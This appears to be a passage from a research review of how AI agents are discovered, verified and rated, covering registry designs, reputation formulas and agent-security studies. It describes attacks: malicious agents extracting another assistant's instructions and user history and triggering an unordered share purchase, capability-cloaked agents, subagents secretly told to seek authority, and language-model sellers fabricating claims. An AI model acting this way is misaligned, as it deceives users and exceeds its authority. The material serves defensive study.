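There are four detailed designs, not counting blockchain registries that also collect reviews. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) adapts the domain name system (DNS), which turns web names into network addresses. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic of Cisco, 2025) describes a directory that reuses existing tools for distributing software. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-layer prototype built at the China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the .cn domain, with a partner at Alibaba Cloud. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is an open standard that Google announced in June 2026. Bu, Courtney and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, GoDaddy, Microsoft and Hugging Face, drafted it in *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*.

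| Design | What it verifies | Who runs it | What a search returns | Tested against an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | The owner's identity, the agent's details and sometimes its abilities | A registration authority and a certificate authority | One address, with a signature and a certificate | No, only a threat analysis on paper |
| AGNTCY directory | That a record is unaltered, and who signed it if anyone did | Many organisations, each with its own registry | A set of matching records in no fixed order | No, only described |
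| Trust discovery architecture | Control of a domain or other identifier | One root, which approves registries, and separate search services | Candidate agents with proof of identity | No, only timed |
| Agentic Resource Discovery | That a catalogue belongs to the domain it names | Anyone who sets up a registry | Ranked entries with relevance scores | No, a tool checks the format |

### Certificates for agent names

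An ANS name contains an agent's protocol, identifier, ability, provider and version, so the traveller's booking agent might be named `a2a://booker.FlightBooking.ExampleFlights.v1.4.0`. To get the name, the company sends its details and a certificate request to the registration authority. The authority uses software or a person to check the company's identity and details against the registry's rules. It then has the certificate authority issue a certificate that ties the name to the company's key. The company has to renew its registration periodically, and the registration authority can revoke it.

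ANS goes further than the other designs in checking what an agent can do. If an agent claims to detect the sentiment of a text, the registry can send it a text with a known answer, compare the reply, and keep a history of results. An agent that fails repeatedly can lose its registration. A single correct answer is weak evidence, because an agent that guesses among positive, negative and neutral will be right a third of the time. Testing a booking agent would be as laborious as with ANTAP, and an agent that recognised the test could behave well only during the test.

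When an assistant looks up a name, ANS finds the matching entries, picks the newest compatible version, checks the signature and certificate, and returns the address. Huang and colleagues present searching by ability as a main aim, but their published procedure also matches on the provider and the agent's identifier, so it suits an assistant that already knows which agent it wants. To handle a request for any cheap flight, the assistant would need a search service on top of ANS.

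The paper lists threats such as impersonation and false registry entries and names a countermeasure for each. Huang and colleagues deferred building and evaluating a prototype to later work, so nobody has shown how often the registration authority would approve a fraudulent agent.

### Records that nobody can edit

The AGNTCY directory computes a digest of each record, a short fingerprint of its contents, and uses it as the record's identifier. If anyone changes a character, the fingerprint no longer matches the identifier, so an assistant can detect the change without trusting the server that delivered the record. To change a record, even its publisher has to issue a new one with a new identifier. Publishers can sign their records but don't have to. Auditors can attach their own signed assessments without changing the original.

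The assistant searches by naming a skill, and can add an industry or special features. The directory keeps a list of records for each of these and returns the records that appear on all the relevant lists. But the publisher fills in the fields that put a record on a list. One of the features in the paper's example is having passed a safety evaluation. An assistant that filters on this feature without checking a signed evaluation is relying on the publisher's unverified claim.

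The search also becomes looser if the directory can't find the list for an industry, because it then drops that condition. An attacker who could make a list unavailable might therefore get his agent into results that the condition would have kept it out of.

Muscariello and colleagues expect to limit fake entries by requiring whoever announces a record to host it as well. This is a weak barrier, because hosting a small text file costs almost nothing. They mention deposits and rate limits on announcements as possible later additions. Each organisation runs its own registry, and the design deliberately has no single root of trust, so no one decides which agents the whole network admits. AGNTCY gives a careful operator good tools for vouching for agents but doesn't require anyone to use them.

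### One registration and one lookup

The trust discovery architecture divides the work among three kinds of service. A root keeps the list of approved registries, the registries enrol agents, and resolvers answer searches. Suppose Example Flights, which owns `flights.example`, wants to join:

1. The company's software creates a private key and a public key.
2. It sends a registry the domain, the public key, and the agent's name, version, address, protocol and skills.
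3. The registry asks for proof that the company controls the domain. The company gives this by adding a record to the domain's DNS entries. If the check fails, the registration ends here.
4. The registry puts the company's description of its agent into a standard format.
5. It adds its own suffix to the domain, which gives the agent a name such as `flights.example.atiagent.cn`.
6. It ties the name to the public key, the version and two certificates, one for dealings within the same platform and one for dealings with outsiders.
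7. It enters the registration in a transparency log, a public record that makes later tampering visible, and publishes the agent's details.

When the traveller's assistant needs a flight, the lookup goes as follows:

1. The resolver has already copied the root's list of approved registries and those registries' records.
2. The assistant asks it for an agent that can book a flight to Oslo.
3. The resolver searches its copy and drops agents whose registration has expired, whose registry has lost approval, or which don't support the level of authentication the assistant requires.
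4. It returns the remaining candidates with their addresses, skills and proofs of identity.
5. The assistant checks the proofs and opens an encrypted connection to the agent it chooses.

The assistant can pick from three levels of authentication. The basic level checks both certificates. The enhanced level also checks the transparency log, and the advanced level adds secured DNS records to confirm that the domain and the key belong together. A higher level makes it harder to impersonate the owner of a domain but gives no more evidence that the owner is honest, so whoever owns `flights-europe.example` could qualify for all three.

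Zhang and colleagues say that the registry verifies the company's description of its agent, but their procedure shows only a conversion to a standard format. The timings also suggest that the check is light. Registration, including 4 milliseconds to review the name, took 58 milliseconds on average, which is too short for a person to read an application or for software to make a trial booking.

The prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations and 29,000 searches a second, which shows that the design could serve a large network. But an attacker with many domains could also enrol agents quickly, because the procedure doesn't limit how many one owner can register. The tests didn't include an attacker. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly registered agent may still produce unsafe results, and they recommend adding behaviour monitoring and risk scores.

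### Catalogues that registries collect

With ARD, a company publishes a catalogue of its agents and tools at `/.well-known/ai-catalog.json` on its own domain, without having to apply to anyone. Registries collect these catalogues much as search engines collect web pages. An assistant sends a registry a request in ordinary language and gets back a ranked list, sometimes with the addresses of other registries to try.

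Each result has a relevance score from 0 to 100, which the draft forbids treating as a rating of trust or safety. Similarly, according to the project's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, trust comes from the people who curate a registry and from the client's own checks, while the protocol only carries the evidence.

That evidence goes in an optional trust manifest, which can hold a cryptographic identity, links to audit reports and a signature. An assistant can search for agents with a particular security audit, but the search matches any entry that lists that audit, so someone still has to open the report and confirm that it is real.

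In the draft, the signature also covers only the trust manifest, which doesn't include the agent's description or address. Someone could therefore change both without invalidating the signature. A signed A2A card would help if the assistant checked it. *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, from specification.website, adds that checking the signature is circular if whoever can alter the catalogue can also replace the key.

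The FAQ says registries must confirm that a catalogue sits on the domain it claims, or has a cryptographic link to it. An example in the May 2026 draft seems to break this rule. A developer called Alice uses GitHub's web hosting service to post a catalogue that includes an agent named under Hugging Face's domain, with no proof linking the catalogue to that domain. A registry that enforced the rule would have to reject Alice's entry, and one that relaxed it would need another way to tell her from an impostor.

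AGNTCY (2026) describes its directory as the storage and routing layer beneath ARD's search interface. A registry could therefore combine ARD's ranked results with AGNTCY's tamper-evident records.

### Open registration and closed lists

Open registration lets a new company compete at once, but it also lets in anyone who can meet the formal requirements. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found IBM's Agent Communication Protocol the most exposed to flooding with junk entries, because it relied on central registries that accepted unauthenticated submissions. It judged A2A largely unaffected because A2A had no central registry. Adding one would therefore give attackers a new target.

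Companies can avoid most of this by searching only a closed list. According to Microsoft, GitHub's agent finder searches either a curated public catalogue or a company's private registry. Google sells a hosted Agent Registry, which gives agents unique names, checks their trust manifests and restricts which outside services they may contact. In June 2026, Google said the product would support ARD within months.

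How much a traveller loses from a closed list depends on what she needs. Suppose there are 990 honest booking agents and 10 dishonest ones, and an operator approves 20 of the honest ones at random. If the honest agents' fares to Oslo are spread evenly between 200 and 300 euros, the cheapest fare on the list will average about 205 euros, while the cheapest among all 990 will be about 200. Most travellers would pay five euros to avoid the 10 dishonest agents, especially since a dishonest agent can quote 190 euros and never deliver a ticket.

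But suppose she needs something unusual, such as a flight for a passenger on a stretcher, and only 10 of the honest agents can arrange it. About 81% of the time, the list of 20 would include none of them. A closed list works well for routine tasks that many agents can do but badly for rare ones, which are a main reason for searching beyond familiar suppliers.

A real operator would also probably favour large companies with lawyers and audit reports rather than choose at random, and a good newcomer might never get the chance to show what it can do.

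### The operator's power over ranking

According to the FAQ, whoever runs a registry controls the answer set. This control protects against attackers, because the operator can exclude them, but it also gives the operator a great deal of commercial power. In comments reported by InfoQ (2026), Jennifer Marsman, an AI engineer at Microsoft, said she expected many such services instead of one global catalogue, and that they would differ in how they rank results, among other things.

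An operator can influence choices without excluding anyone. The strong preference for the first listing in Wang's main experiment amounts to a split of about 86 to 14 between two identical tools. An operator who could fix the order could therefore give one of two equal companies about six times as much business as the other. The orchestrator can shuffle the results, but it can't restore agents that the operator ranked too low to include. According to the FAQ, only the top two or three results are expected to reach the model, so the registry would do most of the selecting.

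A directory operator that also sells its own agents has a reason to rank them first. It can also learn from customers' searches what each company is trying to do. Huang and colleagues suggest hiding this information by sending queries through anonymous relays or using cryptographic methods that conceal what the client looks up.

*AgentHub* (2025) proposes a registry that would make rankings easier to question by giving reasons for each result, such as how well the agent matches the request and how recent the evidence about it is, instead of relying on popularity. The prototype is still only planned, so it is unclear whether orchestrators would use the reasons or whether sellers would learn to manufacture the evidence. Competition between registries might do more to restrain operators, if companies can easily switch.

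### What an attacker can still manipulate

A registry can confirm that an attacker owns a name without detecting that the name resembles someone else's. This could happen under all four designs. Huang and colleagues recommend a managed process for allocating names and settling disputes, perhaps under a body like the one that oversees internet domains. Someone would have to decide whether `flights-europe.example` is fraudulent or belongs to a company that sells European flights.

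A dishonest publisher can also manipulate search ranking. An ARD entry can include sample requests, ideally two to five, which registries use to match the entry to searches. The publisher can tune these just as he can tune the example requests on an agent card.

*Under the Hood of SKILL.md* tested this kind of manipulation with the ranking formula of ClawHub, a directory of skills for agents:

score = word match + meaning match + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

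The attackers only added text to a skill's file to improve its match in meaning. A manipulated skill with no downloads won 94% of the time. The download bonus is a weak defence because it grows slowly, with the logarithm of the download count. If the logarithm is natural, the 579 downloads of an average skill add about 0.51 to its score, and ten times as many would add only another 0.18. The experiment tested skills, but an agent directory that ranks by similar text matching would probably have the same weakness.

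Admission is only as strict as the least strict registry that can contribute results. By default, an ARD registry queries other registries automatically and merges their results with its own. The draft sets a common range for scores but no common method for calculating them, so a careless or dishonest operator could score its own registry's agents too highly and raise their rank in the merged list. Each result identifies its source registry, so an orchestrator can discard results from registries it doesn't accept. It can also request results from only one registry.

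An attacker can also pass the checks honestly and change something afterwards. An ARD entry can contain an agent card's address instead of the whole card, in which case a registry may approve one card and the assistant may later fetch another. AGNTCY's digests would reveal the swap if the registry had stored the card as a record, and Google's Agent Registry can pin a tool or specification to an approved version. With ANS, an assistant that has stored an agent's address can by default keep using it for five minutes after the registry revokes the agent.

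None of these measures covers the program behind the card. A provider can still replace a reliable booking agent with a fraudulent one while the name, key, card and digest stay the same. A registry would notice only if it repeated its tests or if customers reported that their tickets never arrived.

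## The view that an agent should be judged by its record

Most of the checks described so far happen before an agent does any work for a customer. A fraudulent booking agent could have an ordinary-looking card, a valid signature and a listing in a reputable registry, and still never deliver a ticket. People who favor judging agents by their record want orchestrators to rely on how an agent has behaved in the past and how much its owner would lose by cheating.

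*ERC-8004*, an Ethereum standard for registering agents on a public blockchain, acknowledges that cryptography can tie a registration file to an agent but can't guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

### An agent that doesn't match its card

A cloaked agent can do more than its card declares, even if the card is genuine, correctly signed and entirely accurate. Li and colleagues tested capability cloaking in A2ASecBench. They added one cloaked agent to a system of honest agents and compared the system's scores on ordinary tasks with and without that agent.

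| Field | Score without the cloaked agent | Score with it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.853 | 0.682 | 20% |
| Healthcare | 0.872 | 0.595 | 32% |
| Finance | 0.962 | 0.749 | 22% |

They counted the attack as successful if the system did not notice the cloaked agent, and it never noticed in any trial. This 100% success rate is largely a result of the design, because no part of the system compared an agent's behaviour with its card. The cloaked agent was instructed to invent everything, inflate all numbers by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and label its answers as fabricated for a security demonstration, so a host with even a simple instruction to look for suspicious replies might have caught it.

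The lower scores are more informative, but they measure sabotage more than concealment. The system had three remote agents. If they shared the work equally and one gave only worthless answers, the score would fall by a third. That is close to the fall in healthcare and somewhat larger than the falls in the other two fields.

An agent that booked flights properly but kept a copy of every passport number would also be cloaked, yet the scores wouldn't change. A record of completed tasks might never expose it, though it would soon expose an agent that invents its answers.

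### Trust gained during a conversation

An agent can also exploit an orchestrator during a task. A2A lets two agents exchange many messages about one task, and each can remember what the other sent. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a malicious provider can use this exchange to ask for things the task doesn't need, then return a proper answer at the end.

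Unit 42 built two demonstrations in which a financial assistant asked a research assistant to summarise market news. In one, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't ordered. In a normal chat program, the user would have seen only the news summary.

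Unit 42 has not seen anyone use this technique in a real attack, and it attributes the problem to trust between agents, not to a flaw in A2A. It recommends signed agent cards against impostors, but notes that they don't stop a trusted agent from being subverted. Customer ratings might not help much either, because a user who received a good summary of the news would have no reason to complain.

### Turning past dealings into a score

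A common way to summarise a record is the beta reputation score. After r good dealings and s bad ones,

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

An agent with 9 good dealings and 1 bad one scores 10/12, or 0.83. The formula initially treats every success rate as equally likely, then calculates the expected success rate given the dealings so far. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each agent's record, so a new agent scores 0.5 and a single good dealing raises its score only to 0.67. With 90 good dealings and 10 bad ones, the imaginary dealings matter less, and the score is 0.89, close to the actual success rate of 0.9.

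However, a long clean record can hide recent misconduct. If an agent steals from a customer after 999 good bookings, its score drops only from 0.999 to 0.998.

A moving average reacts faster because it gives more weight to recent results. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses one so that agents can recover from past errors. The usual form is

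new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × latest result

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the score forgets. If α is 0.1, an agent with a score of 0.9 that fails completely on one task drops to 0.81. But after seven perfect results it is above 0.9 again, so an agent could cheat on every eighth booking and keep recovering.

Other designs change what goes into the score. *DART* (2026), a reputation system for groups of agents, deducts points for failed tasks, long delays, unusual behaviour, and abilities that don't match the task. *AgentReputation* (2026) separates kinds of work, so that a good record in fixing software bugs doesn't count as evidence that an agent can audit security. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests replacing the single score with signed credentials, each issued by another agent and limited to a particular skill or field. The traveller's assistant could then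 ask for an agent with a good record in booking flights rather than in general.

### How ERC-8004 stores feedback

ERC-8004 makes agents' records public, so that no single marketplace owns them. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed it in August 2025 as an extension of A2A for agents that have no existing reason to trust each other. It has run on the Ethereum blockchain since 29 January 2026, and on two others since a few days later. According to Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, it consists of three registries:

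- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that lists its services, which can include the address of its A2A card.
- The reputation registry stores clients' feedback. Each entry has a score and up to two tags naming what the score measures, such as success rate. A linked file can add details of the task and proof that the client paid.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. For example, other parties could repeat the job with their own money at stake, or the agent could supply a cryptographic proof that it ran a particular program.

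A client can withdraw its feedback, but the entry stays visible and marked as withdrawn. Anyone can attach a reply, so Example Flights could answer a complaint by showing that it had paid a refund.

Xiong and colleagues found no working validation registry on the three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Users therefore had reviews but not the independent checks that the standard includes for high-stakes work.

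The reputation registry bars an agent's owner and operators from rating it, though an owner could still rate it from a second account (a Sybil attack). An earlier draft also required the agent to authorise each client before they could leave feedback. This would have reduced spam, but a dishonest agent could have refused to authorise the clients it planned to cheat.

The identity registry creates another risk by letting an owner transfer an agent to someone else. Feedback stays with the agent's number, so a fraudster could buy a well-reviewed booking agent and use its record to attract customers.

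### When a better record increases the temptation

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) presents an economic model of when reputation alone keeps an agent honest. An agent with a better and longer record gets more business. It therefore has more future income to lose by cheating, but it also handles more money that it could steal.

The simplest case is one where the record changes so slowly that an honest agent's business stays constant. The model's equations then reduce to a single comparison. Cheating pays if

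θv − K + βN > fv / (1 − β)

Here v is the money the agent handles in each period, θ is the share of it that the agent could steal, and f is its fee as a share of v. K is the cost of starting again after being caught, and N is the value of the business it could then rebuild. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the present value of one euro received in the next period. The left side is the value of cheating once and starting again, and the right side is the value of staying honest.

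Suppose a booking agent keeps 5% of the money it handles as a fee when honest, but could steal all the money it handles in a week. Its β is 0.9. Starting again would cost 20,000 euros, and the new business would be worth almost nothing.

| Money handled per week | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 euros | 5,000 euros | −10,000 euros |
| 100,000 euros | 50,000 euros | 80,000 euros |

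The agent stays honest while it is small, but it would cheat once its good record had brought in ten times as much business. Without a deposit, more business increases the temptation to cheat whenever θ(1 − β) is greater than f, as it is here (0.1 against 0.05). With a β of 0.99, honesty would be worth 500,000 euros to the larger business, and cheating wouldn't pay. Gatta and colleagues expect β to be closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, so reputation should work better for busy agents than for ones that rarely get work.

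The deterrent is weakest when new identities are easy to obtain and newcomers can win customers quickly, because K is then low and N is high. All else equal, a platform deters cheating more by erasing the old record than by adding a bad mark to it, since a long record can keep attracting customers despite the mark.

These results are about a model, and Gatta and colleagues don't test them on real agents. The model also assumes that an agent, or whoever controls it, correctly calculates the gains from cheating.

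### Deposits

A deposit gives the agent something to lose besides its future business. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for governing markets of agents, would require an agent to pay a deposit into escrow before accepting a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the harmed party or an insurance pool. ERC-8004 leaves forfeiture rules to the validation services.

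In the example above, cheating is worth 30,000 euros more to the large agent than honesty. A deposit slightly larger than that, about 30% of the money the agent handles each week, would remove the advantage.

Deposits also make honest agents lock up money they could use for something else. If the platform set the same percentage for everyone, the small agent would have to lock up about 3,000 euros even though it had no reason to cheat. Gatta and colleagues note that deposits make honest business less profitable, which can also change how much an honest agent spends on quality. Large companies could probably afford the deposits more easily than new companies.

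### Penalties based on complaints

A deposit or a rating only deters cheating if someone notices it, and a platform often sees nothing but complaints. Some misled customers never complain, and some satisfied ones complain by mistake. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty called CARP for this situation. In each round, a seller's reputation recovers slightly and then falls by

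penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1 and D is the complaint rate. The platform ignores complaints up to the rate τ. The constant c sets the overall severity, and λ sets how much harsher the penalty is for highly rated sellers. They need a harsher penalty because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so fewer of those it misleads complain.

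In the experiments, τ was about 0.075 and λ about 3.6. A seller with a complaint rate of 5% would lose nothing. At 17.5%, the penalty would be 0.1c for a seller with no reputation and 0.46c for one with a perfect reputation.

Yang and colleagues tested CARP in simulated markets built from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each market had 30 language-model merchants, which received some of their products' true features and wrote listings to attract buyers. They counted any added feature that the full catalogue didn't support as a fabrication. Under competitive pressure, fabrication rates were between 63% and 80%, even though the merchants had instructions to be honest.

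The next table shows how much of its sales an honest merchant kept under each rule. All its losses came from mistaken complaints.

| Rule | Sales kept by an honest merchant |
|---|---|
| CARP | 100% |
| Beta reputation | 96% |
| Moving average of complaints | 96% |
| Alarm when complaints accumulate | 96% |
| Flat penalty | 91% |
| CARP with no complaints ignored | 89% |

CARP also had the best overall result for all four models tested, counting both misled buyers and honest merchants' lost sales. But every merchant in this comparison also had SPARC, a second component that prompted it to reconsider its recent behaviour whenever its rating fell. Without SPARC, the penalty hardly changed how much the merchants fabricated. With SPARC and a memory of earlier rating drops, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points in the two closed ones.

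This is a serious limitation for stopping fraud, because a dishonest seller has no reason to install SPARC. CARP would still reduce that seller's sales, but the overall results don't show how well CARP alone would protect buyers.

The group also told merchants to keep their fabrications just below the level that would bring a penalty. The models misjudged the limit and lost reputation, but still misled 24% to 35% of buyers under CARP. The beta score and the moving average did about as well as CARP. A cheating merchant that calculated perfectly would mislead only about 2% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints became four times as common.

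The models were all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might calculate better. The merchants also couldn't drop a bad rating by returning under a new name, the main danger in Gatta and colleagues' model.

### New agents and large tasks

A rule that requires a good record can keep honest newcomers out. If every assistant requires a beta score of at least 0.8, a new booking agent needs three good dealings to qualify, but no assistant will give it the first. In Gatta and colleagues' model, an agent without a record also attracts no business, so they give each new identity a small amount of activity to start with.

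A platform can help new agents build a record by sending them some work, but a cheat returning under a new name would get the same help. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes limiting what a new agent can do instead of excluding it. Agents that have earned little trust would face a cap on the value of each transaction and compulsory oversight, and both would loosen as their records improved. The traveller's assistant might let a new agent book a 40-euro train ticket with her approval, but not a family holiday.

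Caps also help against an agent that behaves well until a large task arrives. The beta score counts all dealings equally, whatever their value, so 100 honest bookings at 30 euros each would give an agent a score of 0.99. If it then took a group booking worth 8,000 euros and kept the money, it would gain far more than it had earned in fees. A cap tied to the value of earlier bookings would block the group booking, and a deposit covering the full 8,000 euros would remove the profit from the theft.

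Judging an agent by its record puts honest specialists at a disadvantage. A new company that arranges flights for passengers on stretchers can't build a record with cheap bookings, because every job it takes is expensive.

### Judging whether the work was good

All these scores depend on someone judging which dealings were good. A missing ticket is easy to notice, but a traveller who paid 290 euros may not know a 240-euro fare was available, and so may leave a good review. *AgentReputation* proposes that a score should show how the work was checked, since a quick automated test deserves less confidence than a careful expert review.

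Software can confirm that a ticket exists and cost less than 300 euros. For more complex work, Tomašev and colleagues expect that an AI judge would have to compare the result with the contract and approve or block the payment. They warn that independent bodies would have to supply these judges and protect them from manipulation. Like SecCard's judge, these judges would have to read text written by the agent they are assessing.

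Buyers' own models may not be reliable reviewers. When Yang and colleagues showed four models an honest listing and a version with invented features, all four usually preferred the invented one. Even the least susceptible model preferred it 80% of the time when it contained a single invented feature.

It can also be hard to decide who was at fault. If the traveller's assistant sends the wrong date, the booking agent may get a bad review for doing what it was told. *Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore asks auditors to distinguish an agent's own failures from malicious instructions it received, which becomes harder as more agents pass a task along.

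### Checking conduct during the task

A record only helps after some customers have had bad experiences. Li and colleagues propose that applications also watch agents at work and flag behaviour that doesn't fit what their cards declare. For instance, if a flight-booking agent started asking about the traveller's investments, the assistant could stop the task. They also want agents to provide attestation, which is verifiable evidence of what the program behind a card can do.

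Tomašev and colleagues propose restricting agents as well as monitoring them. Each agent would register a role, such as data analyst, and the market's systems would give it access only to the data and functions that the role needs. An agent with a hidden ability to move money could do little harm with it if the market never let the agent reach a payment service.

Unit 42 recommends that the orchestrator guard against manipulation within a session by keeping a summary of the user's original request and comparing each of the provider's messages with it. If the conversation moves too far from the request, the orchestrator should end the conversation. The user should confirm sensitive actions, such as payments, through a separate channel that the model can't influence, for example a phone notification.

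Neither Li and colleagues nor Unit 42 reports testing these checks. Comparing against the original request would probably catch a booking agent that asked for a list of the assistant's tools, but it would be less useful against one that asked for a passport number, because an honest agent may need that to issue a ticket.

None of these checks can cover what an opaque A2A agent does on its own server. Role restrictions apply only to actions that pass through the market's systems. Once the booking agent has the passport number, it can keep a copy without sending any message that the assistant or the market could check.

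## Whether a verified or famous name improves the choice

People who put identity first expect a verified name to help the traveller because a company with a lasting name has something to lose by cheating, and a customer it cheats can refuse to deal with it again. Critics reply that a signed card can still contain false claims, and that a name can itself do harm if the orchestrator trusts it too much.

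### A valid signature on a false card

Suppose the owner of `flights-europe.example` signs a card that advertises the cheapest fares to Oslo, but the agent behind it quietly adds 60 euros to every ticket. The traveller's assistant can verify who signed the card, but the signature doesn't help it detect that the claim is false.

Defenders of identity verification answer that provenance was never meant to prove that a card's claims are true. A fare has to be checked separately, and the result is of little use unless the assistant knows whose fare it checked. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues similarly treat a card's provenance and the trustworthiness of its text as complementary. The signed but false card therefore shows only that signatures are not enough.

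In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated ten agents that reported their own quality, three of which overstated it by enough to rank above all the others. A router that always picked the agent with the highest claimed quality got an average quality of 0.55, against 0.68 for random choice. Signatures would not have helped, because the three agents could have signed their inflated scores.

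When the router used "attested" scores, quality rose to 0.95, but the simulation used the true values as the attested scores. Relying on claims was worse than chance in only 10 of 36 variations, mostly those with many dishonest agents and large exaggerations. Prakash also ran ten tasks on real Claude models. Choosing agents by self-claimed scores gave an average mark of 8.90 out of 10, while choosing by attested scores or at random gave 9.30. That test was too small to show any benefit from attestation.

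Identified sellers with no criminal intent can make false claims too. *Toolflation* (2026) found that seller agents that were told only to compete exaggerated what their tools could do, whichever model ran the agents. It recommends that marketplaces check claims against how the tools behave.

### Accountability depends on the buyer

The case for deterrence is mostly theoretical so far. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) predicts that lasting, authenticated identities will lead sellers to exploit buyers less when the sellers value future business. It also predicts that companies will adopt verification first in frequent or high-value relationships, so a single booking with an unfamiliar agent might be among the last to benefit.

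Putting a name on a claim doesn't by itself cost the seller money. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compares free announcements by sellers with warrants backed by money in escrow. In theory, buyers should respond to the warrants and ignore the announcements. A signed claim falls between the two, because the seller can't deny having made it, but a lie costs the seller money only if someone acts on it.

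Buyers' agents may fail to act on a seller's reputation. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, in which some sellers advertised poor cars as better ones. The deceptive sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 while honest sellers' stayed nearly perfect, but the buying models did not use this difference systematically. They still avoided most of the fraud. When nine of the twelve sellers were deceptive, they earned only 10% to 17% of the revenue, partly because buyers passed on suspicious listings. An operator who wants to exclude known offenders would do better to enforce the ban in ordinary code than to leave it to the model.

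### Changing the label on a subordinate agent

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests the critics' other charge, that names attract undue trust, in a large experiment. In its benchmark, TrustFork, an orchestrator has four subagents. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so it has to decide which subagents to consult, whose advice to follow and which may act. One subagent has secret instructions to ignore a risk, carry out an attack or seek more authority. The other three try to serve the user.

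In one task, the user asks for more disk space, and an installed cleaning program would delete every cache directory. The orchestrator lets a subagent falsely labelled as belonging to the orchestrator's own model family run the program. It allows the subagent that really belongs to that family only to inspect the script.

The labels could give a subagent's model, its tier (a maker's strongest model or a cheaper one), or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family. Each kind of label was true in one condition and false in another, and in a seventh condition the orchestrator saw no labels. The orchestrator could consult subagents freely, or had to consult exactly two or all four. The benchmark has 1,890 tasks based on 30 risk scenarios. Mao and colleagues ran the tasks on 16 systems, each pairing one of eight orchestrating models with one of three harnesses (the software that connects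 a model to its subagents and tools). Of 30,240 runs, 27,826 were valid.

The next table gives the main label effects for the eight systems that used the OpenCode harness.

| False label | What happened to the risky subagent | True labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | The orchestrator obtained its answer | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| | The orchestrator adopted its advice | 55.4% | 70.4% |
| | Its advice governed the action taken | 18.1% | 25.3% |
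| Model | The orchestrator consulted it first | 21.9% | 33.5% |
| | The orchestrator adopted its advice | 56.2% | 70.8% |
| Tier | The orchestrator consulted it first | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| | Its advice governed the action taken | 14.6% | 18.5% |

In all eight systems, the risky subagent received more work when it had a false family or model label. False tier labels increased its share of work in some systems and reduced it in others.

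The percentages in the first two rows of the table can't be shares of the same total, because an orchestrator can't adopt advice in 55% of tasks if it obtained that advice in only 26%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### How well the labels were isolated

Mao and colleagues attribute these shifts to the labels because a task can change a subagent's label without changing the model behind it. But their comparisons don't fully isolate the labels. The seven displays, three secret goals and three consultation rules make 63 combinations, exactly the number of tasks per scenario, so the four pools of subagent models did not vary independently of the labels. Mao and colleagues also say that their worked examples change label and pool together.

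In one of these examples, the orchestrator never consulted the risky subagent when it was in position D under true labels, but gave it the work when it was in position A under exchanged labels. The exchange was between B and C, so the risky subagent's own label had not changed. Its position or the different pool could explain the result just as well. The agreement among the eight systems doesn't rule this out, because all eight ran the same set of tasks.

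Other controls were better. The orchestrator never saw the secret instructions, two reviewers checked every task, and the team repeated failed runs regardless of how safe the results were. A language model scored the runs. On 96 runs that experts also scored, it agreed with them 92.7% of the time on whether the orchestrator had kept following contradicted advice.

### Advice that other subagents contradicted

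The paper's headline figure is that orchestrators acted on the risky advice in 72.0% of cases where another subagent had contradicted it. This is an average over all the displays, including hidden labels, so it measures how stubborn the orchestrators were rather than what the labels did. The rates varied widely:

| Orchestrator | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 48.6% | – | 55.4% |
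| GPT-5.6-Luna | 75.1% | – | 53.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92.0% | – | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.0% | 66.7% | – |
| GLM-4.7 | 86.1% | 57.7% | – |
| Minimax-M3 | 77.7% | 48.0% | 65.3% |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 90.9% | 83.1% |

The paper counts 760 runs in which a risky subagent kept its authority after contradiction, less than 3% of all valid runs, so some of these rates may rest on few cases. The two Kimi models had the highest rates but left the least harm of the OpenCode systems, so the rate doesn't predict harm well. Minimax-M2.5 under OpenClaw did badly on both measures.

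The harness mattered partly because it determined what the orchestrator could read. A safer answer was visible in 65.6% of OpenCode tasks but only 20.0% of OpenClaw tasks.

TrustFork mainly measures how much weight an agent's advice receives once the agent is on the team. An operator had already chosen the four subagents, and in two thirds of the tasks the orchestrator had to consult a fixed number of them. Where it consulted all four and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The traveller's assistant is at an earlier stage, where it has to choose which unfamiliar company to approach. The figures on which subagent was consulted first are more relevant to that choice, but they concern model names, not companies' names on agent cards.

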